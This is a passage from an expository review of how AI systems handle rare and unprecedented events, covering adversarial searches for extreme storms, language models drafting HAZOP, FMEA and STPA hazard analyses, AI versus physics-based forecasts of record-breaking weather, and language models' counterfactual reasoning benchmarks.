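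The storm's severity depends on α, the weight the researchers chose for the penalty on changing the starting weather. With α five times as large, the altered Fiona reached a pressure of about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it reached 896 hPa. An emergency planner who uses such a storm should therefore ask how much the starting weather had to change.

Is the storm physically possible? A search that exploits every detail of a model may exploit its errors too. Hakim and Agrawal ran three checks that bear on this:

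- They reran the altered starting conditions in two finer versions of the model, which have separately trained components. The storm stayed in nearly the same place and reached 927 and 929 hPa, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of the coarse version.
- They compared the trough with weather-balloon records going back to the early 1960s. Its temperature fell to −22 °C, while the record for that date and hour was −21 °C at one Virginia station and −20 °C at another. The trough is at the edge of what anyone has measured there at that time of year.
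- They made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures. None of the resulting storms came close. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3 percent of such random changes would produce one, but this says nothing about how often the real atmosphere would.

These checks make the storm credible, but they aren't conclusive. The model used for the search is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and its unaltered forecast made Fiona far weaker than the real storm, whose pressure stayed around 930 to 935 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal say the next test is to run the altered conditions in a detailed conventional weather model. They also stress that the method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. A grid operator could use the storm to test an evacuation plan or a repair schedule, but not to decide how much to spend on sea walls.

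### Can language models list the hazards?

All these searches need a list of things that can go wrong. Engineers usually write this list in long meetings, using established methods. Several recent studies have used language models for the same task.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature were too high, too low or absent. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, a plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one by experts. The models' worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently use the right vocabulary and still describe events that make no sense for the plant. The models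 also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, so their worksheets give an operator few other ways to reduce a risk.

The models in these tests are old by now, and the amount of information they receive also affects their results. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part or step can fail. *From Documents to Database* (2025) tested whether a small language model could name the places where 12 types of industrial equipment can fail. When the model received the whole guide document for the equipment, 99 percent of its answers were right and it found 84 percent of the locations experts had listed. It did far worse without documents.

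Models can also add to what experts have found. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied radiotherapy planning software that experts had already analysed twice in this way. Team members used four language models to propose 190 failure modes. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that the earlier analyses didn't contain. Three of these were high-risk, and all three were about responsibility. In the worst one, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, though they said their own procedures made it less likely. The study looked for additions, so it doesn't show how many of the experts' failure modes the models would have missed.

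The models were much worse at ranking risks. FMEA scores each risk from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. The models' average product was 110, compared with 36 for the experts.

An operator can't correct for this by scaling the scores down, because in other work the models err in the dangerous direction. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on industrial cases in which a car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. The models had to describe each hazard and rate its exposure, severity and controllability, which together determine a safety level under the standard ISO 26262. When the prompt included three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But the best score for matching the experts' account of how the malfunction leads to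 harm was 0.20. Models often lost points here because they left out crucial details of the situation. The best score for safety levels, averaged so that common levels don't dominate, was 0.261.

Some of these errors were false-safe conclusions, meaning that a dangerous situation was reported as safe or left out. Across the nine models, 14.9 percent of the cases that needed a safety level got none. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 percent. For the most dangerous level in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. Writing out the reasoning made the ratings less safe here, although it can make an answer easier to review.

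Models can also miss hazards that come from a combination of conditions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) found that models reliably compared single sensor readings with their limits, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were elevated together. The city's hot day with a warm river is one such combination.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers and ask when each command would be unsafe. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two Google engineers working part-time for five months found defects that, if fixed earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Language models have struggled with STPA. In *Large language models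 powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, failed to reason about the system as a whole and didn't follow up on their earlier answers. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried ChatGPT on automatic braking and electricity demand management. They found it unreliable without human help but concluded that a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts.

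Newer models do better on at least some of this work. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, had an STPA tool analyze its own design and counted how many of 29 expected safety principles it recovered. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. The tool creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe, so a model can't accidentally omit one. But a model also writes the list of controllers and commands, and a controller missing from that list gets no entries. Tetteh and colleagues also warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist. They didn't compare the results with engineers' work.

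### When engineers see the AI's list first

Suppose an engineer would find each hazard with probability 0.7 and a model would find it with probability 0.5, independently. If they work separately, their combined list covers 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85 percent of hazards. If reading the model's list first narrows the engineer's thinking and lowers the engineer's probability to 0.4, the combined list covers 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent, the same as the engineer would find alone.

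*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) warns that engineers who start from an AI's analysis may adopt its categories, spend their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it left out, while managers may cut the time for the work because the first draft took minutes. Siddique recommends either that people and the AI work independently before a lead analyst merges the results, or that engineers finish their own list before asking the AI what is missing. The argument draws on research about how people use automation, but the paper's numbers for safety engineering are estimates, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a control room.

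### What the search leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that a search can find only what its simulator and list of disturbances allow. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed each instruction after a fixed delay. The search therefore couldn't find a collision caused by a bad altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the system. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that help pilots avoid sudden maneuvers toward another aircraft, so the search could make a case look more likely than it was.

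A missing cause can also distort how a search ranks the failures it finds. In the earlier example, where the simulator leaves out the gas pipeline, the agent can still switch off both unit A and the reserve, but it will treat the double failure as much rarer than it is and favor other paths. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) similarly criticizes HAZOP, fault trees and other traditional tools because their assumptions about what causes accidents predate today's computer-heavy systems.

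Near-miss records can help fill gaps in a simulator because they include causes that nobody thought to model. A utility could check whether the search could have produced each of its own past incidents. If a meter froze last year and the simulator cannot represent that, for example, the list of disturbances is too short. Near-miss records are also incomplete because voluntary reports, like those in the NASA database, under-represent catastrophes.

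A mixed team helps for a similar reason. Siddique notes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, and recommends combining people who know the standards, the equipment and how it fails in daily use. Several copies of one language model are a poor substitute, because they are likely to overlook the same things.

The list of disturbances should also include failures of the AI itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that when many agents run on the same underlying model, a fault in that model affects them all, and adding more agents doesn't dilute the effect. Their subject is finance, but a regional grid could have the same problem if several utilities bought the same planning agent. Testing failures in one utility's agent at a time wouldn't show what happens when all the agents fail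 together.

Some causes are hard to include in a simulator. The worst new hazard Nair and colleagues found was a staff member assuming the software had done the check, and a simulator of beams and doses doesn't model what staff assume.

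## Do AI weather forecasts hold up beyond the historical record?

Researchers have tested AI on unprecedented events more thoroughly in weather forecasting than in any other field. They can check every forecast against the weather that followed, public archives hold years of forecasts from competing systems, and places somewhere on Earth are always setting new local weather records. Researchers can also compare AI with strong physics-based forecasts, which weather services have spent more than half a century improving. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare the two approaches on extremes.

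Many resource decisions start from a weather forecast. Grid operators use the next day's forecast temperature to estimate demand and decide how much reserve to hold. If the forecast for a heat wave is three degrees too low, their demand estimate will be too low as well. Reservoir managers may release water early to make room for expected heavy rain, and officials order evacuations based on a storm's forecast position and strength.

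### Physics-based models, learned models and ensembles

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture move from one moment to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one. The equations still apply to weather outside the historical record, although the model has to approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a thundercloud.

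A learned model is a neural network that predicts the weather 6 or 12 hours ahead from the current weather, then uses its own output as the next input to forecast further ahead. Developers usually train it on ERA5, an ECMWF reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of the physics-based model. Learned models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models and are very accurate on average. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast, one of the best known, beat ECMWF's main single forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. But most learned models still get their starting conditions from a physics-based system. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI shifts the need for physics-based modelling without removing it.

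A single forecast gives one number, such as 38 °C on Friday. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starts. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 10 of 50 members predict more than 40 °C on Friday, the ensemble gives that event a probability of 20 percent.

Operators can weigh such a probability against costs. Protection that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth buying when the probability p is above C/L, because the expected loss pL then exceeds C. An operator who can hire a spare generator for $5,000 to avoid a $500,000 loss should do so at any probability above 1 percent. But if no ensemble member reaches the dangerous temperature, the ensemble gives a probability of zero, and no protection seems worth buying.

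### Taking strong storms out of the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control version, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms.

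The researchers trained each version five times and tested it on the 20 Category 5 storms in their data for 2018 to 2023. The two versions trained with strong storms forecast these fairly well, though a little too weak, while the version trained without strong storms failed. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all forecasts from the two versions trained with strong storms showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, the level of a Category 5 storm in ERA5. The other version showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days.

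This is a false-safe conclusion, since the forecast shows a moderate storm when a devastating one is coming, and the user can't tell from the output that it is wrong. Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem either, because the version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without strong storms from just one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These did much better in that basin than the version trained without strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. On 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the one trained on all the data. Including storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had not helped the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably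 because the two kinds of storm form differently. FourCastNet could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on strong storms in another, but not after training on weaker tropical storms.

### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

Dubai Airport had 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Yet five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both forecast more than 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

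Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. In extrapolation, a model learns from weaker storms around Dubai and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from equally strong storms of the same kind in other places. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

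To tell the explanations apart, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no storm of this kind outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged, so a model that extrapolated from local storms should have kept its skill. But GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

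This is good evidence for translocation but not proof. Strong storms in the altered data had too little rain, which could have taught GraphCast a false rule and damaged any ability it had to extrapolate. Retraining from scratch without those storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive.

They also found that having examples in the training data isn't always enough. For five of the wettest storms of this kind from 2020 to 2023, each with 90 mm or more in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though it had been trained on data that included a storm with 126 mm. Part of the reason is that neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, so they smooth out small areas of intense rain.

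### A year of broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasts on every record in a year instead of on single events. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017. The ERA5 data for 2020 contain 162,751 values that broke these records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heat wave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events.

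The researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all cases, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models predicted too few records and understated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event went beyond the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near that record. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so an operator who runs all three doesn't get three independent warnings.

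Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they learn from the same history. Two studies in October 2026 tested this and disagreed. Both also questioned how the earlier comparison measured error.

### Why a good average looks too mild

Developers often train single-forecast models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose Friday has an 80 percent chance of reaching 35 °C and a 20 percent chance of reaching 45 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The expected squared error of a forecast x is:

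0.8(x − 35)² + 0.2(x − 45)².

Suppose that on certain days the temperature has an 80% chance of reaching 35 °C and a 20% chance of reaching a record 45 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 45 = 37 °C. A model that minimizes this error would therefore forecast 37 °C on every such day and never predict a record, even if its odds were exactly right. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts can hide extremes in the same way. In one case in *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the average of ECMWF's ensemble showed a hurricane as too weak because the members put the storm in different places.

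HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it can predict 45 °C. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing it with a forecast of the average isn't like for like. The growing errors don't prove there is a cap either. As Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*, even a perfect forecast of the average falls further short as testers pick more extreme days. For example, a forecast of 37 °C misses a 41 °C day by 4 degrees and a 45 °C day by 8.

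Averaging explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it can't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. If a single run predicted 35 or 45 °C at random, with the true odds of 80% and 20%, its average squared error on 45-degree days would be 0.8 × 10² = 80. The averaged forecast of 37 °C has a squared error of only 8² = 64 on those days, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

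For temperature, much of HRES's advantage may come from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting conditions. They also scored operational versions of two AI models against the HRES data, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, scoring all the models against the same reference each time. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own data were the reference. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

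Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used a different method to compare the same models over the same year in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They turned each single forecast into a range of probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. They fitted the correction on the same data they used for testing, so the result shows how much useful information the forecasts contain, not how well a corrected forecast would do next year.

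### Why testers shouldn't score only the record days

The other measurement problem comes from picking cases by their outcome. This is easiest to see with the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. The score for one day is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event happens on 1 day in 100, and each of two forecasters gives the same probability every day.

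| Forecast | Score on event days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Always 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A fair test of disaster forecasts sets the threshold for an event in advance and scores every day. If only the days with disasters are scored, a forecaster who always predicts disaster gets a perfect score. Over all days, that forecaster does about 100 times worse than one who gives the true frequency. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring only disasters rewards exaggeration.

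To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues ran checks that count false alarms as well as missed records. HRES also did better on those checks, so the dilemma alone doesn't overturn their result.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts for land areas in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely use raw output.

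Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records that occurred were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. In July 2022, London, Paris and Brussels all broke their records. Twelve hours before London's reading, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was still too low.

These percentages count only the cases where a record occurred, so they favour any ensemble whose forecasts are too hot or too widely spread. The corrected physics-based ensemble, for example, missed only 9 to 16 percent of records, about the same as the AI ensembles, but this was partly because it forecast records too often.

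The Brier score also penalizes false alarms. Researchers usually report it as a skill score, 1 − (the model's score ÷ the reference's score), so 24 percent skill means a score 24 percent lower than the reference's. For records forecast three days ahead, skill relative to the raw physics-based ensemble was 24 percent for WeatherNext 2, 21 percent for GenCast and 14 percent for the corrected ensemble.

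Wessel and colleagues also checked tail calibration, which is how reliable the probabilities for extreme events are. Three days ahead, the physics-based ensemble underestimated the chance of records, which occurred 1.48 times as often as its probabilities implied. The ratio was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and about 0.95 for GenCast, both close to the ideal of 1. It was 0.72 for the corrected ensemble, which overestimated the chance of records. When a record was broken, the AI ensembles' probabilities for how hot it would get were also reliable.

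These results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases and the HRES data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the HRES data, which Wessel and colleagues consider more reliable. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some lead times.

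Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave a more independent check. WeatherNext 2 had 10 percent skill for station records three days ahead and 19 percent at three and a half days, when most land areas were in daylight. But 50 to 52 percent of station records were higher than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. An operator planning for one town can expect even the better systems to miss many local records entirely.

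### Cold, wind and records broken by wide margins

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested two- to ten-day forecasts from WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles for heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. They moved the threshold further and further past the old record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month. If a town's July record is 40 °C and its yearly July maximum has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the threshold two standard deviations above the record is 43 °C. Their main score assesses both the forecast probability of a record and how extreme the weather is forecast to be, and it includes every day.

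For temperatures at the old record, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one two days ahead, by 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2 to 10 percent for heat and 9 to 17 percent for cold. For heat two standard deviations past the record, the two-day advantage was larger, at 55 to 62 percent.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 28 cases of heat that extreme occurred, some of them probably in the same heat waves. Most of WeatherNext 2's gain came from days without such heat. The physics-based ensemble gave such heat an average probability 8.3 times as high as how often it occurred, so false alarms badly hurt the ensemble's score. On the 28 cases of extreme heat, WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18 percent worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms save an operator money but don't improve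 warnings of actual disasters.

Wessel and colleagues found that the same physics-based ensemble underestimated the probability of records. The two studies used different references, grids and thresholds. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that defining records with ERA5 may penalize the physics-based ensemble, because its typical temperatures differ slightly from ERA5's, and that this could explain part of the growing heat advantage.

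The results for cold are more convincing. On the cases that actually occurred two standard deviations past the record, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's average error was about half as large.

For winds at the old record, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one, while a small version of GenCast did 29 percent worse than it two days ahead. At longer lead times, two of the three better ensembles lost their advantage for the most extreme winds. Ten days ahead, the probability WeatherNext 2 gave to winds two standard deviations above the record was more than five times what their frequency justified, so a grid operator who relied on it would often prepare for storms that didn't come.

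### Tropical cyclones

Sun and colleagues' experiment did not show how well newer models forecast cyclones when their training data include strong ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. For the 2025 storms, they compared the model behind WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI model assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score.

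The AI model's peak winds were too weak, though, especially in the first days of a forecast. The physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. The AI model reproduced the link between low pressure and strong wind, so its storms were realistic in structure but too mild. One possible reason is that ERA5, its main training data, also understates cyclone winds. An emergency planner could reasonably use the model to decide which stretch of coast to evacuate, but should take the expected wind speed from another source.

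AI models don't always predict a cyclone's position better than physics-based models, either. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark in which a physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn.

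### Other hazards and a warmer climate

The best AI ensembles now forecast local heat records over land, up to five days ahead, better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did in 2022. Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking weather. However, almost all the studies of records they reviewed tested single forecasts, so the ensemble results are the better guide for heat.

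The good results for heat don't show that AI can extrapolate, because translocation could explain them, as it seems to explain the Dubai forecast. A temperature of 40 °C was a record for London in 2022 but is common in southern Spain, so a model trained on the whole world had many examples of such heat. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

There is less evidence on heavy rain, and it is more mixed. Rain varies over short distances, and the reference data are less reliable. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), GraphCast understated extreme rainfall in India's 2022 and 2024 monsoons much more than other AI models, while AIFS came closer to the observations. An operator therefore can't assume that because one AI model has forecast rain well, another will too.

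Combining AI and physics-based models has worked well. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a detailed physics-based model of the region. Messori and colleagues report that the combination gave useful warning of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale forecast came from a physics-based model.

Which system is better also depends on the cost of protection. In another study in their review, HRES caught more extremes and AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was worth more to users with cheap protection and large potential losses, such as the operator with the $5,000 generator, while AIFS was worth more to users whose protection was expensive.

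A warmer climate will make the reliability of AI forecasts harder to judge, because weather will break records more often and by wider margins. Translocation can help when one region's new weather resembles another region's past weather, but no training archive contains weather that is new everywhere. Developers could add simulated extremes to the training data, including storms like those Hakim and Agrawal generated. FourCastNet improved when its training data included strong cyclones, which suggests this could work, but Messori and colleagues say training on simulations of warmer climates is largely untested.

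## Can language models reason correctly from a hypothetical premise?

A grid operator can use a weather forecast to estimate how hot Friday will be, but not to work out what would happen if a power line failed that afternoon. The operator might ask a language model that second question. Language models learn mostly from text, so how well they can answer depends partly on what kind of information the text contains.

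### Why records alone aren't enough

Suppose the alarm at a pumping station sounds on one day in ten, and water pressure drops on exactly the same days. Low pressure may be setting off the alarm, or a faulty alarm may be slowing the pumps, which lowers the pressure. The records would be the same either way. But disconnecting the alarm would end the pressure drops only if the alarm was causing them. If low pressure was setting off the alarm, pressure would still drop on one day in ten.

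The causal hierarchy theorem (Bareinboim et al., 2022) generalizes this point. According to the summary in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), even complete knowledge of what people could observe is almost always too little to answer every question about interventions. "Almost always" here means that exceptions exist, but they are so finely balanced that a causal model drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

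Similarly, knowing the effect of an intervention can't always answer a counterfactual question. Suppose a trial finds that half of pumps fail with a new lubricant and half fail without it. The lubricant might do nothing, or it might save every pump that would have failed and ruin every pump that would have survived. The trial's results fit both cases, but only in the second would a pump that failed with the lubricant have survived without it.

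The theorem means that the information needed to answer a what-if question has to come from somewhere other than records of what happened together. Language models may still be able to answer such questions, because their training text includes reports of experiments, engineering manuals and physics textbooks, and a user can put the causal rules into the question.

### What a dependable agent must have learned

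Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after its surroundings change. The operator from the last section illustrates their method. Hiring a spare generator for $5,000 is worth it if the main supply has more than a 1 percent chance of failing and causing a $500,000 loss.

Suppose someone will switch off a certain power line with probability q, and the main supply never fails while that line is on. Hiring the spare is worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches 1 percent, and an agent that always makes the best choice starts hiring it when q reaches 4 percent. Even if the agent never says so, an observer can work out that switching off the line makes the supply fail 25 percent of the time, because 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01.

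Richens and Everitt prove a general version. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer who knows the best decision under every such change, and under every random mixture of changes, can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the payoff. They also cover agents that are only nearly optimal. They measure the shortfall as regret:

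δ = (expected payoff of the best policy) − (expected payoff of the agent's policy).

When regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it, and the reconstruction may omit weak causal links. In the example, an agent that started hiring at 5 percent instead of 4 would lose at most $1,250 on average, and its decisions would imply a failure rate of 20 percent instead of 25.

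This result applies only to an agent that decides well after every local change to every relevant variable, including variables it can't see. No benchmark tests a language model on all of those changes. The result also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model from training data that don't contain enough information to determine one. And an agent whose decisions contain the right information might still be unable to explain it or use it to answer a question in words.

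The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't change the environment. Hiring a spare generator fits this assumption if the spare doesn't affect whether the main supply fails, but rerouting power doesn't, because it changes the load on other lines. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such decisions. According to its title, the follow-up *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), makes this extension. The reconstructed model covers observations and interventions, so it generally wouldn't answer counterfactual questions like the one about the lubricant.

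So an agent needs causal knowledge to be dependable under all these changes, and it can rarely get that knowledge from records alone. Neither theorem shows how much causal knowledge a particular language model has, so an operator needs tests to find out.

### Following rules given in the question

The simplest tests put all the causal rules in the question, so the model isn't missing any information. Chen, Singh and colleagues, in *CounterBench*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, wrote 1,200 yes-or-no questions of this type. The events have invented names, so a model can't rely on remembered facts. A short question in their style would be:

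"Kelp and Ziklo together cause Blim. Blim causes Dorv, and Dorv causes Yupt. Ziklo occurred. Would Yupt occur if Kelp did not?"

To answer it, a model has to:

1. Keep the observed fact that Ziklo occurred.
2. Set Kelp to "did not occur", whatever really happened.
3. Follow the rules forward. Blim needs both Kelp and Ziklo, so it doesn't occur. Without Blim there is no Dorv, and without Dorv there is no Yupt. The answer is no.

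This assumes that the listed causes are the only causes of each event. Real equipment is rarely so simple. For example, a pump can stop because of a power cut or a blocked intake. The questions therefore test whether a model can follow stated rules, but not whether it can tell when the rules are incomplete.

Early results were poor. Guessing scores 50 percent because half the correct answers are "yes". Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored 52.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.9 percent. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. The best of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68 percent. Chen and colleagues (2025) had two doctoral students who knew causal inference answer 200 questions from an earlier version of the test. The students averaged 97.75 percent but took four hours.

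Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to write down the causal graph and work through it step by step. This raised GPT-4o's score to 75.8 percent. In 86 percent of the remaining errors, the models extracted the rules correctly but made mistakes in following them.

The researchers therefore wrote a stricter prompt, CoIn. The model lists the rules and known facts, then follows Pearl's three steps, working out each event from those it has already settled, and checks every value against the rules. With CoIn, GPT-4o scored 89.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3 91.8 percent. Longer chains were still harder. In the earlier version, GPT-4o mini with CoIn fell from 92 percent on questions with five events to 73.5 percent on those with nine.

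Newer models do much better than the early ones. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on CounterBench, with scores ranging from 76.7 percent for Qwen3-Max to 85.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores are well above chance, but even the best model got about one in seven problems wrong, and a short computer program could solve them all once someone had entered the rules.

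Giving a model such a program doesn't help if the model enters the rules incorrectly. Chen and colleagues tested a method in which the model translates the question for causal-inference software, and GPT-4o scored only 51.4 percent with this method. They had to rebuild the method from a published description, so the original might do better.

### Premises that contradict what a model has learned

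Invented names keep a model's existing knowledge out of the test. In real questions that knowledge is usually useful, but it can get in the way when an operator asks about something unusual. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built a set of 1,800 logic problems called CounterLogic to measure this. The model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether it is true. An argument in this style would be:

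"Either all felines are cats or all cats are Siamese. Some felines are not cats. Therefore, all cats are Siamese."

The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five other datasets. On average, the models were right 72 percent of the time when the conclusion agreed with general knowledge and 58 percent when it contradicted it. Negation widened this gap a lot, but adding more steps to an argument didn't. For either-or arguments like the one above, the gap was about 32 percentage points.

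Joishy and colleagues halved the average gap, to 7 points, by first asking the model whether the statement was true in the real world and then asking in a separate turn whether it followed from the premises. The benefit disappeared when they put both requests in one prompt. An operator could try the same approach with an unusual scenario by first asking which of its assumptions differ from normal operation.

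All 11 models are old now, and logic puzzles about cats are very different from resource decisions. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) used 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. For 26 of them, the question was whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. In one case, Israeli daycare centres started fining parents for late pickups, and more parents came late. The correct answer was that fewer parents would have come late without the fines, but only 39 percent of answers to that question were right.

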